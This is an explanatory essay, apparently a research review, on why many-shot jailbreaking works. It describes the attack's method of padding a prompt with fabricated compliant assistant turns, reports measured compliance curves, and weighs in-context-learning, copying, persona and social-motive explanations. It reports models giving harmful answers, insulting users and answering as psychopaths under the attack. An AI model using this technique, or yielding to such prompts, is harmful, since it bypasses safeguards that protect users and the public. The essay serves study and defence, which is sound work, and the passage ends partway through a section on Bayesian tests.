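# Why many-shot jailbreaking works: in-context learning or a motive to conform

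## What is many-shot jailbreaking, and why is its cause disputed?

Many-shot jailbreaking is a way of overriding an AI assistant's refusals by filling its prompt with many examples of an assistant doing what this one would normally refuse to do. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model past its safety training, and a "shot" is one example. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) described the effect in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* and showed it in leading models of the time, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The cause is still disputed. Two years later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that the mechanism "remains unexplained", before offering their own explanation.

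### How a text predictor comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another.

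Developers set those weights in stages. During pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, whether a novel, a forum argument or a chess game, and has no settled habit of helping users or refusing requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the base model on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic trains its models on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", making helpful replies more likely and harmful ones less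 likely.

A refusal, then, is a continuation that post-training has made very probable after a certain kind of request. The compliant answer still has some probability, usually a tiny one. (Companies may also put filters around a model to block harmful text, but those are separate software and do not change what the model itself would write.)

The attack needs a large context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a window of 2,048 tokens. By early 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and a year later some held a million or more, the length of several long novels, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers.

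In a chat, the context window holds the whole conversation as one text, with special tokens marking who is speaking. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) lists the usual roles: "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. Post-training teaches the model to treat the three differently. Assistant turns in the training data usually show the behavior developers want, so text labeled "assistant" normally resembles what the model would have written itself.

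### Learning from the prompt

If a prompt consists of "sea: mer", "bread: pain" and then "moon:", a capable model continues with "lune". The prompt doesn't mention French or ask for a translation, and the model's weights haven't changed. The two completed pairs are enough to change how the model responds to the third word.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and studied it in GPT-3. They typically used 10 to 100 completed pairs, called demonstrations, because that was how many would fit in the prompt. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Researchers have since proposed several theories, including Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). In-context learning is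 still only partly understood, so citing it doesn't fully explain why many-shot jailbreaking works.

Researchers once used in-context learning for some of what post-training does now. Marks and colleagues recall that in 2021 researchers got a model to act like an assistant by placing fourteen conversations in its prompt, each showing an assistant being helpful. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same method to elicit harmful behaviour, filling the prompt with conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

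A many-shot jailbreaking prompt contains a long invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with many requests of a kind the model would refuse, followed by the real request. After a handful of these demonstrations, the model normally still refuses. Anthropic tested up to 256, and the model tended to answer at the higher numbers. Compliance rises along a smooth curve as demonstrations are added, and performance on harmless tasks improves along the same kind of curve, so Anil and colleagues suppose that similar mechanisms cause both.

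"Jailbreaking" is a slightly misleading word for what the researchers saw, because some of their tests didn't involve forbidden information. In some of these, the model insulted people who had asked ordinary questions, and in others it answered a yes-or-no personality questionnaire as a psychopath would. An explanation has to cover a general shift in behaviour that includes answering dangerous requests.

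### Why people reach for a social explanation

A person who sees everyone else break a rule tends to break it too. In *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, Molleman, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) asked 750 Americans to click on whichever of 100 squares had lit up most brightly, but paid them more for clicking squares further to the right. Each participant chose, saw what an earlier participant had done, and chose again. On a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (the most profitable violation), seeing someone take the top payment moved the second choice up by about 0.15, while seeing someone obey the rule moved it down by about 0.01.

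A model that complies with a harmful request after 256 bad examples can seem to be conforming, as a person might. Researchers already describe models in such terms. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported that "social proof", the tactic of telling someone that others already do something, helped get AI models to override their own safeguards.

But even among people, the behaviour does not reveal the motive. Molleman and colleagues mention that the conduct of people close to us might influence us more because it may be more informative, or because we may want to fit in and avoid disapproval. Their experiment measures the size of the influence but does not distinguish between these reasons. In *Why people follow rules*, participants who had watched peers break a rule were more likely to break it in a later round with no peers present. A changed view of what is acceptable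 explains this more easily than a wish to fit in, and other participants did judge violations less inappropriate after seeing some.

The comparison with a crowd also has a more basic fault, which is that the prompt contains no crowd. Anil and colleagues formatted their demonstrations to look like a dialogue between a user and the model under attack, so the compliant answers appear where the model's own earlier replies would. This is the standard layout, though others exist. If a human parallel helps, a closer one is a person who has said yes two hundred times and now faces another request of the same sort.

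Models do show something like this persistence. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) ran simulated conversations made up of questions that models often refuse. On one of their two sets of such questions, three open models refused about 90% of the time right after a refusal and about a third of the time right after an answer. The closed models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved largely the same way. However, the researchers had sorted the questions so that similar ones came next to each other. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one regardless of what came earlier in the conversation, so some of the persistence may come from the sorting.

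In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) placed a "Yes" or a "No" in the model's own previous turn, as the answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed by exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from the first. Across 22 open models, the first answer shifted the second, although the experimenter had written the first answer and nobody had asked the models to be consistent. Armstrong describes the earlier answer as evidence in the prompt, which could have this effect without any wish to be consistent. The demonstrations in a many-shot prompt may also work as evidence, without any motive to conform.

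### Four candidate explanations

A prior is how probable something is before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is how probable it is afterwards. For example, the probability that a text is an English–French vocabulary list is small before reading any word pairs and close to 1 after two or three. A model's "beliefs" in this sense are descriptions of how its predictions shift, and the term doesn't imply that the model ponders anything. A persona is the character, with its traits and values, whose words the model is producing. A social motive is a goal concerning one's standing with others, such as winning acceptance or avoiding disapproval. Someone who conforms out of a social motive should conform less when there is nothing to gain by it.

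One account is that the model infers a latent task, meaning the unobserved rule or source that could have produced the demonstrations. Each compliant answer is evidence for a source that answers everything, and enough of them outweigh the low prior probability that post-training gave that source. A simpler account is that the model copies. Circuits in the network find earlier places in the text that resemble the current one and make whatever followed them more probable. In a many-shot jailbreak prompt, compliance always followed, so these circuits can repeat it without representing any task or character. A third possibility is that the model changes persona. The demonstrations describe an assistant with different values, and the model continues writing as that assistant, which would not refuse. Finally, the model may have something like a social motive and comply to match what others do or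 to please the person asking. On this view, the demonstrations matter because they show whether each answer is likely to meet with approval or disapproval.

These accounts overlap, which is a large part of why the dispute is hard to settle. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats a persona as one of the things a model can infer, which connects the task account to the character account. Copying circuits might carry out this inference. A social motive might belong to the persona. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the characters it writes, and a character drawn from human text could well be eager to please. More demonstrations should increase compliance under all four accounts, so we cannot tell them apart from the headline result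 alone.

Chen and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the model's internal activations. They gave two open models the same harmful request after 1 to 16 demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations rose, the activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. They argue mathematically that reading the demonstrations shifts the activations roughly as a small round of fine-tuning on the same examples would. The derivation is a first-order approximation that assumes small steps, so it supports a resemblance to fine-tuning but not the equivalence they claim. It also doesn't show what the temporary "training" changes, which could be the model's belief about the task, its tendency to copy or its character.

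### What depends on the answer

Each account points to a different remedy. If the model is inferring a task, developers can make the demonstrations weaker evidence, for instance by removing the role labels that present them as the model's own turns, which Ackerman and Panickssery tested. If particular circuits do the copying, engineers could try to suppress them. If the problem lies in the model's persona, developers would need to make the Assistant character more stable. If the cause is a social motive, they could train models to care less about approval, but that effort would be wasted if no such motive exists. Anil and colleagues pointed out early that the first two remedies carry a risk. If the circuits behind the jailbreak also serve ordinary in-context learning, suppressing them may damage the model's ability to pick up a task such as translation from two word pairs.

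The explanations also lead to different forecasts for stronger models. In the 2024 tests, larger models of the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer demonstrations. Anthropic suggested that larger models are often better at in-context learning. If so, the weakness should grow with capability unless developers counter it. Under the inference account, the weakness could grow or shrink, since a model that is very good at working out where a text came from might conclude that somebody wrote the dialogue to trick it. Simple copying gives less reason to expect either trend, because repeating earlier text takes little sophistication.

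If the persona account is right, susceptibility depends on how firmly post-training fixes the Assistant persona, and it is uncertain how that will change. In its summary of the persona selection model, Anthropic worried that longer and more intensive post-training could make AI systems less persona-like. Evidence about characters in today's models would then be less useful for predicting how later ones behave. If the cause is a social motive, susceptibility depends on what training has rewarded. A stronger model with such a motive might also judge its audience better and comply only when that seemed likely to please them.

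## How does compliance change as demonstrations are added?

Compliance rises smoothly as a prompt gains demonstrations, following a curve regular enough to describe with an equation. The main measurements come from models released before 2025, which companies have since replaced, so the specific numbers are out of date. The shape of the curve still matters for identifying the cause, because each of the four accounts has to explain it.

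### Counting harmful answers

Anthropic's 2024 experiments, by Anil and colleagues, included a simple count. The researchers put harmful questions to Claude 2.0 after different numbers of demonstrations and recorded how often it gave a harmful answer. They used Claude 2.0 itself as the judge, prompting it to sort answers into refusals and harmful responses. On 2,000 examples that people had labelled by hand, its verdicts were right about 98% of the time. These are the percentages of harmful answers for four kinds of request:

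| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 32 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| 64 | 14 | 37 | 33 | 31 |
| 128 | 29 | 51 | 64 | 40 |
| 205 | 39 | 73 | 68 | 57 |

The rates were still climbing at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

Anil and colleagues report that the attack on Claude 2.0 doesn't work at all with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256. That summary fits some behaviours better than others. In the test of whether the model would insult people who asked ordinary questions, it did so more than 50% of the time after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90% of the time after 256. But after 205 demonstrations, it still gave harmful answers to fewer than half of the violent and hateful requests.

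About 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B give the psychopathic answer nearly every time on the yes-or-no personality questionnaires. Four companies trained these models, each in its own way, so a quirk in one company's post-training is unlikely to be the cause.

A separate group within the team repeated the Claude 2.0 test with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, the model complied with 31% of the requests. The best earlier attack on that benchmark had a 2% success rate.

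Anil and colleagues published no error bars for the original experiments, and outsiders cannot repeat most of the work because it relied on proprietary code, data and models.

### Measuring probabilities instead

A count of harmful answers is a blunt instrument when such answers are rare. If the chance of compliance rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with a few hundred questions will probably record zero both times. So the researchers also looked at the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, written in advance. They took minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is the negative log-likelihood, and averaged it over many questions. An answer that is certain scores 0. An answer with a probability of one in ten scores 2.3, and one in a thousand scores 6.9. Lower therefore means more compliant. (Google's models are missing from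 the comparison because Google did not let users read these probabilities.)

This measure is harder to interpret when the answers are long. The probability of a paragraph is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is always tiny, and the score can run into the hundreds. The score falls if the model becomes more willing to comply, but it also falls if the model only picks up the tone, length and layout of the demonstrated answers, since the test answer shares them. On the questionnaires the answer is just yes or no, so the score tracks the behaviour much more closely. The measure is most useful alongside the counts, which don't depend on exact wording.

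### The power law

On every harmful behaviour they tested, Anil and colleagues found that the average score followed the same kind of equation:

negative log-likelihood = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations. C sets how high the curve starts, since the score is C + K when n is 1. Researchers call C the intercept because it fixes where the line begins on a graph with logarithmic axes. The exponent, α, sets how fast the score falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), so a larger α means faster learning from the prompt. K is a floor that the score approaches as n grows but never goes below. If K is zero, the graph on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −α.

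Suppose K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 10, and the harmful answer is a single word. After one demonstration the score is 10, which means the answer has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. After 25 demonstrations the score is 2 and the probability is about 14%. After 100 the score is 1 and the probability is about 37%.

If C doubles to 20, the starting probability of compliance drops to about 1 in 500 million, more than 20,000 times lower than before. Yet the score still reaches 1 with only four times as many demonstrations, at n = 400 instead of n = 100. Changing the exponent has a much larger effect. With C back at 10 and α halved to 0.25, the score doesn't reach 1 until n = 10,000. A floor would also help, because if K were 2, the probability could never pass 14%. These differences matter because post-training, in the 2024 tests, mainly raised the intercept and left the exponent much as it was.

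The same arithmetic explains why the table seems to show a tipping point. With C = 20, a tester who tried ten demonstrations would see compliance about once in 550 attempts and might conclude that nothing was happening, even though the probability would already have risen nearly a million-fold. The model need not switch suddenly from refusing to complying, and an explanation that relies on a sudden switch has to account for the steady rise before it. The choice of curve isn't completely settled, though, and Bigelow and colleagues have since fitted an S-shaped one to results from persona questionnaires.

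The simple equation also fails at n = 0, where it gives infinity. Anil and colleagues therefore tried a modified version, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is another constant. It gives C + K when the prompt contains no demonstrations and approaches a simple power law when n is much larger than n_c. It fitted the questionnaire results well even at small n, but they concede that this may be only because it has an extra constant to adjust.

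A power law alone does not identify the mechanism that produces it. Anil and colleagues show this, perhaps unintentionally, with a toy model of in-context learning in which one attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier tokens) averages summaries of the demonstrations. With n demonstrations, the typical error in that average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To a first approximation, errors in opposite directions cancel in their effect on the expected success rate, and the remaining effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit along a power law with an exponent of 1.

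The researchers found another mechanism that could produce the same exponent. Attention heads usually place some of their attention on the token that marks the start of the text, and that share shrinks as demonstrations fill the prompt. The researchers left it to later work to test whether either mechanism operates in real models. But if averaging is enough to produce a power law, then finding one is only weak evidence for an account of many-shot jailbreaking that predicts it.

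### Harmless tasks and larger models

The same curve also appears on tasks unrelated to safety, which is more telling than its shape. Anil and colleagues gave a model increasing numbers of solved examples from six such tests, including LogiQA (logical reasoning), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and Winogrande (identifying what a pronoun refers to). On all six, the correct answers became more probable along a power law.

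This supports the accounts based on in-context learning. A wish to fit in might explain why a model joins in with insults, but it does little to explain why solved logic puzzles make the next puzzle easier. A defender of the social account could say that one process improves the puzzle-solving, another produces the insults, and both happen to follow a power law. Averaging easily produces such curves, so that coincidence isn't absurd, but it requires two mechanisms where one might be enough. Anil and colleagues cautiously call the similarity "some evidence" of a connection. They also ran the harmless tests on the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, not on the finished assistant, so the two sets of curves don't come from quite the same network.

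Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so each doubling of the demonstrations had a greater effect on them. This is what one would expect if many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning. All the models compared had gone through reinforcement learning.

Results from an older family of Anthropic models, with up to 52 billion parameters, complicate the finding that larger models learn faster from the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best-fitting equation had one term that depended only on the number of demonstrations and another that depended only on model size. Larger models did better at every prompt length, but extra demonstrations helped large and small models at the same rate. That equation did not fit the results on the psychopathy questionnaire. Larger models therefore learn faster from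 the prompt on some tasks but not others, so the headline result is weaker evidence than it appears that larger models will be easier to jailbreak.

### Changing the labels and the topics

In the social account and some versions of the persona account, it matters who is speaking in the demonstrations. Anil and colleagues varied the speaker labels in the insults test. In one version they swapped the labels, so that the insulting replies were attributed to the user and the ordinary questions to the assistant. In others they translated the labels into another language or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". All these changes moved the intercept substantially but hardly affected the slope.

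The change in intercept suggests that post-training had tied the model's refusals partly to the standard chat format. If the model were trying to stay consistent with its own past replies, attributing those replies to the user should have weakened the effect of each one, but the unchanged slope suggests it did not.

Anil and colleagues themselves provide a way around this objection. They first averaged a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, across 1,000 conversations to find a direction that separates the user's label from the assistant's. They then replaced the two labels in ordinary conversations with arbitrary words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activations for these words shifted towards the matching ends of that direction. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, which initially put the two words the wrong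 way round.

The model quickly learns which label belongs to which speaker. After a few exchanges with swapped labels, it may again treat the insulting replies as the assistant's. The experiment therefore shows that the printed label has little effect on the rate of learning, but the speaker's identity may still matter.

The result also does not hold everywhere. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the standard labels with invented ones in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the slope became significantly flatter on three sets of harmful questions. It did not change significantly on insults, the only behaviour on which Anil and colleagues had tried changing the labels, so the two studies may not conflict. Perhaps the labels matter more when the model has to overcome a trained refusal than when it only has to be rude, though neither team tested that.

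Varying the topic of the demonstrations gives clearer evidence of why the attack works. When Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after demonstrations that all concerned discrimination, the attack failed. When the demonstrations covered every category except deception, it worked about as well as if deception had been included. For most other categories, leaving out the matching demonstrations made the attack somewhat less effective, but compliance still rose steadily with the number of demonstrations.

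Simple copying, in which a model repeats the words that followed similar words earlier on, cannot easily explain this, because the varied demonstrations contained no deceptive answers to repeat. The model must have picked up something more general, such as the habit of complying. Inference about a hidden task explains the pattern well. Many answers on a single subject are good evidence that their source will discuss that subject, but only weak evidence that it will discuss anything. Answers on many subjects are hard to explain unless the source has few limits. A change of persona explains the pattern nearly as well, since someone who gives harmful help on every other subject would probably give it on this one too. If the model copies compliance itself and not particular words, that might explain why varied demonstrations work. It has more trouble explaining why narrow ones fail, since they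 show just as much compliance.

### A replication and a contrary result

Ackerman and Panickssery also repeated the basic measurement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between 0 and 48 demonstrations, adding two at a time and changing nothing else. Averaged over 100 test questions at each length, the negative log-likelihood again fell along a power law. Prompts with 4 demonstrations mostly failed to get an inappropriate answer, but with 48 the model was highly susceptible. This is useful confirmation on a model that anyone can download, though it isn't fully independent, because Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study and Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024.

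In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that in some open models refusals weaken as the prompt gets longer, even when the added text is harmless. If that is right, part of what looks like learning from examples may be a general failure of safety training in long texts. None of the four accounts describes such a failure.

Kim and colleagues' main test prompts, however, also told the model to play a role. When a safe instruction replaced that one, the models mostly resisted. The long text may therefore have helped a different kind of jailbreak succeed, which makes the results hard to compare directly with those from Anthropic's prompts, which relied on the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues also counted successful attacks instead of measuring probabilities. Over part of the range, their success rate fell as the number of demonstrations grew, which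 a power law does not predict.

The topic experiment on Claude 2.0 partly tests whether prompt length alone explains compliance. A long run of demonstrations about discrimination did not get the model to help with deception, so length was not enough in that case. But Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics in the Llama and Qwen models they tested, and they suggest that the two teams' results may differ because they collected demonstrations differently. The importance of variety is some of the best evidence that models infer a task or character from the demonstrations, but that evidence comes largely from one family of models.

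### Where current models stand

The 2024 figures are not a reliable guide to the assistants of late 2026. By the time Anthropic announced the attack, it had already briefed other developers and added mitigations to its own systems, and several generations of models have followed. Recent safety evaluations provide a lot of information about general resistance to misuse, but little about how compliance changes as demonstrations are added.

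Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests made in one message and over several turns. Its table of contents lists long context under capabilities, not safeguards. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and handled multi-turn conversations about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Multi-turn conversations differ from many-shot prompts as a test because in an ordinary conversation the model writes its own replies and can refuse from the start.

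Outside testers have found that jailbreaks rarely work on the first try against some leading models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from the safety-testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker describes the attacks as a mixture of single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, so these figures provide little evidence about many-shot prompting in particular.

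These results don't show whether newer models have a higher intercept, a smaller exponent or a real floor. Any of these could produce a low success rate, and so could filters outside the model. For example, Fable 5.1 refuses some biology and cybersecurity requests that Mythos 5.1 answers for approved users. The two have identical weights, and their refusals differ only because Anthropic has put stricter safeguards around Fable.

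## Is the model inferring which task it has been given?

One explanation for the smooth rise in compliance is that each demonstration gives the model evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. This idea predates many-shot jailbreaking. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked why a network trained only to predict text can learn from examples in a prompt. They argued that a network must work out what sort of text it is reading to predict it well, and that in-context learning is a by-product of this skill.

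### Hidden sources in the training text

Training text comes from many sources, such as encyclopedia biographies, recipes and arguments between strangers. The text isn't labelled with its source, but the source shapes every sentence. A short Wikipedia biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A network that recognises a biography from its first sentence will predict the second sentence better, so pre-training favours networks that can do this. Xie and colleagues call the hidden source a "latent concept", which plays the role of the latent task.

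Their example is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On their account, the two completed lines are evidence for a source in which nationalities follow names, and the prediction comes from that source. In general, the probability of an answer is a weighted average over every source the text might have:

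P(answer | prompt) = sum over sources of P(answer | source, prompt) × P(source | prompt)

The second factor, the posterior, concentrates on one source as demonstrations accumulate, so the average comes to match that source's prediction.

Prompts like this are unnatural, which makes their source harder to infer. Real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples is improbable under every source the network has learned. Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the inference still works as long as each example provides more information about its source than the joins obscure. With enough examples, the error then falls to the lowest possible level. Longer examples help because they provide more information.

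To test this, they invented a small artificial language called GINC and wrote 1,000 documents in it, about 10 million tokens. Each document came from one of five hidden sources, each with its own word-order patterns. They trained small transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) and LSTMs (an older kind) on these documents. Both became more accurate with more examples in the prompt and with longer examples. When all the training documents came from a single source, extra examples made no difference. In-context learning also failed when the words in the training documents followed one another at random, and when the prompts came from sources that were not used in training.

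If large models also fail on unfamiliar sources, the demonstrations in a jailbreak select something the model already knows how to imitate rather than teaching it anything new. For the jailbreak to work, an assistant that answers every request would have to resemble some source in the training text. Human writing includes many candidates, such as villains in fiction and experts with no scruples.

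### From evidence to odds

The argument is easiest to follow with only two sources, one that complies with every request and one that refuses harmful ones. Let D stand for all the demonstrations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives

P(comply | D) = P(comply) × P(D | comply) / P(D)

and the same equation holds with "refuse" in place of "comply". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(D):

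P(comply | D) / P(refuse | D) = [P(comply) / P(refuse)] × [P(D | comply) / P(D | refuse)]

On the left are the posterior odds. On the right are the prior odds, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the demonstrations are from the complying source than from the refusing one. If the demonstrations are independent once the source is known, this ratio is a product with one factor for each demonstration. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

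posterior log odds = prior log odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios of the demonstrations

A demonstration with a ratio above 1 favours the complying source, while a refusal has a ratio below 1 and favours the refusing source. An exchange that both sources would produce equally often has a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so it favours neither.

Suppose the prior odds for the complying source are 1 to 10,000 and each demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 2 in its favor, so each one doubles the odds. After 13 demonstrations the odds are 8,192 to 10,000, still slightly against. After 14 they are 16,384 to 10,000, a probability of 62%. In natural logarithms, the prior odds are −9.21 and each demonstration adds 0.693, so the odds would be even at about 13.3 demonstrations.

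If the evidence grows only as the square root of the number of demonstrations, 100 demonstrations count for as much as 10 did before. The total still has to reach 13.3, which now takes about 177 demonstrations (13.3 squared). The table shows the probability of the complying source under each assumption.

| Demonstrations | Evidence grows steadily | Evidence grows as the square root |
|---|---|---|
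| 4 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 16 | 87% | 0.16% |
| 64 | over 99.99% | 2.5% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 9.3% |
| 144 | over 99.99% | 29% |
| 256 | over 99.99% | 87% |

The square-root column looks much more like the measurements from Claude 2.0, which resisted a handful of demonstrations and then complied more and more often over the next two hundred.

A stronger prior also affects the two cases differently. If the prior odds are 1 to 100 million, the log deficit doubles. The number of demonstrations needed then rises from 14 to 27 if evidence grows steadily, but from 177 to 707 if it grows as the square root. Doubling the intercept of a power law with an exponent of 0.5 also quadrupled the number needed. In this account, the prior corresponds to the intercept, and the growth of the evidence corresponds to the exponent.

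A likelihood ratio of 2 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it seems too low given how firmly assistants refuse. If the refusing source would comply with only one in a hundred requests, each compliant demonstration would multiply the odds by about 100, and two would bring prior odds of 1 to 10,000 to even. Claude 2.0 needed dozens of demonstrations before it answered most harmful requests, so an ideal reasoner choosing between these two sources would have complied after far fewer.

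Perhaps the model updates much more weakly than an ideal reasoner would. Or perhaps the analysis needs a third possible source for the prompt: a user who has typed out an invented dialogue and sent it to an assistant that still refuses. This possibility predicts the compliant demonstrations as well as the complying source does, so no number of them would count against it, and a model that gave it a high enough prior would be immune to the jailbreak.

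### Why later demonstrations seem to count for less

The square root in the example comes from the power law, C n^(−α), leaving out its floor. Bigelow and colleagues add this up over N demonstrations, which gives approximately

C / (1 − α) × N^(1 − α)

When α is 0.5, the total grows as the square root of N. They then assume that the evidence for the demonstrated behaviour grows at this rate too. If b is the prior log odds and γ is the evidence from a single demonstration, the balance tips at

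N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

Putting in −9.21, 0.693 and 0.5 gives the 177 of the example.

This slowdown is an assumption chosen to match the observed curve, and Bayes' rule does not require it. With two sources and independent demonstrations, each new demonstration is less surprising as the complying source becomes more probable, but its likelihood ratio stays at 2. The drop in surprise alone is therefore no reason to give later demonstrations less weight.

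Redundancy is a better reason for a model to discount additional demonstrations. Demonstrations are seldom independent, since they may share a subject, a style or an author. The fiftieth answer about one topic therefore adds little evidence to the first forty-nine.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, account for redundancy by subtracting a penalty from the log-odds for every pair of similar demonstrations. The penalty per pair would have to be smaller in long prompts. Twelve demonstrations form 66 pairs, but 200 form 19,900, so even a tiny fixed penalty would eventually make the total evidence shrink as demonstrations were added. Zhang and colleagues tested at most 12 demonstrations, too few for this effect to be more than barely visible.

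### A learning curve with a prior in it

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the account into an equation that researchers can fit to data. After n demonstrations, the expected probability that the model gives to another example of the same kind is

[ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn + 1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn + 1)] / [ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn)]

ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated task and the alternative. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a single example of the demonstrated kind under each task. K is an efficiency coefficient that lets a demonstration count for more or less than one full update. Arora and colleagues included it because models read token by token and some examples are more informative than others.

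The whole expression is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two tasks. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.45 and K = 1, it starts at about 0.45, reaches 0.73 after 14 demonstrations and then approaches 0.9. If K is 0.5, each demonstration counts for half as much, and the initially unlikely task becomes the more probable one after 27.

K is the same for every demonstration, so in this equation the log odds rise linearly with the number of demonstrations, and the remaining distance to P₊ eventually shrinks exponentially. Arora and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues thus give Bayesian accounts that differ on how evidence accumulates, so calling a model Bayesian does not determine the shape of its learning curve.

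Arora and colleagues compared their law with the power law, the modified power law that also works at zero demonstrations, and a logistic (S-shaped) curve plotted against the logarithm of n. They first trained small networks on the GINC language. In the hardest test, they fitted each law to the first 5% of a learning curve and used it to predict the rest. They then fitted the laws to complete curves from seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The errors below are fractions of the average probability, so 0.05 means a typical error of 5%.

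| Law | Extrapolation error, synthetic data | Fitting error, real models |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Modified power law | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian law extrapolated best on the synthetic data. When the researchers fitted the laws to the complete synthetic curves, all of them performed almost equally well, and the Bayesian law narrowly came last. Extrapolation is the harder test, because a flexible curve can match the points it was fitted to without predicting new ones.

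The fitted priors for the five hidden sources were roughly equal, which matches the training data, drawn equally from all five. That agreement is better evidence than a small error. Longer examples also gave a higher K, as they should if they carry more information. However, GINC is a favorable test because its designers built it from hidden sources of exactly the kind the theory describes.

On the real models, the tasks included two reasoning benchmarks, three personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests. All four laws fitted much less well than on synthetic data, and most differences between them were not statistically significant, though the logistic curve did fit significantly better than the Bayesian law. In its simplest form, a logistic curve in the logarithm of n means that each doubling of the demonstrations adds the same amount to the log odds, which is an even sharper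 slowdown than the square root. The gap in fit is too small to be strong evidence, but it does not support the idea that evidence accumulates steadily.

Arora and colleagues write that "we do not claim to have proven that LLMs are Bayesian learners", because laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. But the terms in their law have a meaning, so a researcher can use it to ask, for instance, whether post-training has lowered a model's prior for harmful behaviour or changed what the model knows about it, a distinction that a plain power law can't express.

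### Does in-context learning obey Bayes' rule?

Curve fitting is an indirect test, so some researchers have looked for things that a Bayesian reasoner could never do. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes one such test. A model sees 50 flips of a biased coin and estimates the probability of heads on the next flip. It then makes up 25 more flips and estimates the probability again with those flips added to the prompt. The made-up flips contain no information about the coin, so although they may change a Bayesian reasoner's estimate in a single run, its average estimate over many runs must equal the original one.

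Statisticians call this the martingale property. Any system that applies Bayes' rule to observations whose order doesn't matter must have it, so a system that clearly violates it isn't applying Bayes' rule in that way.

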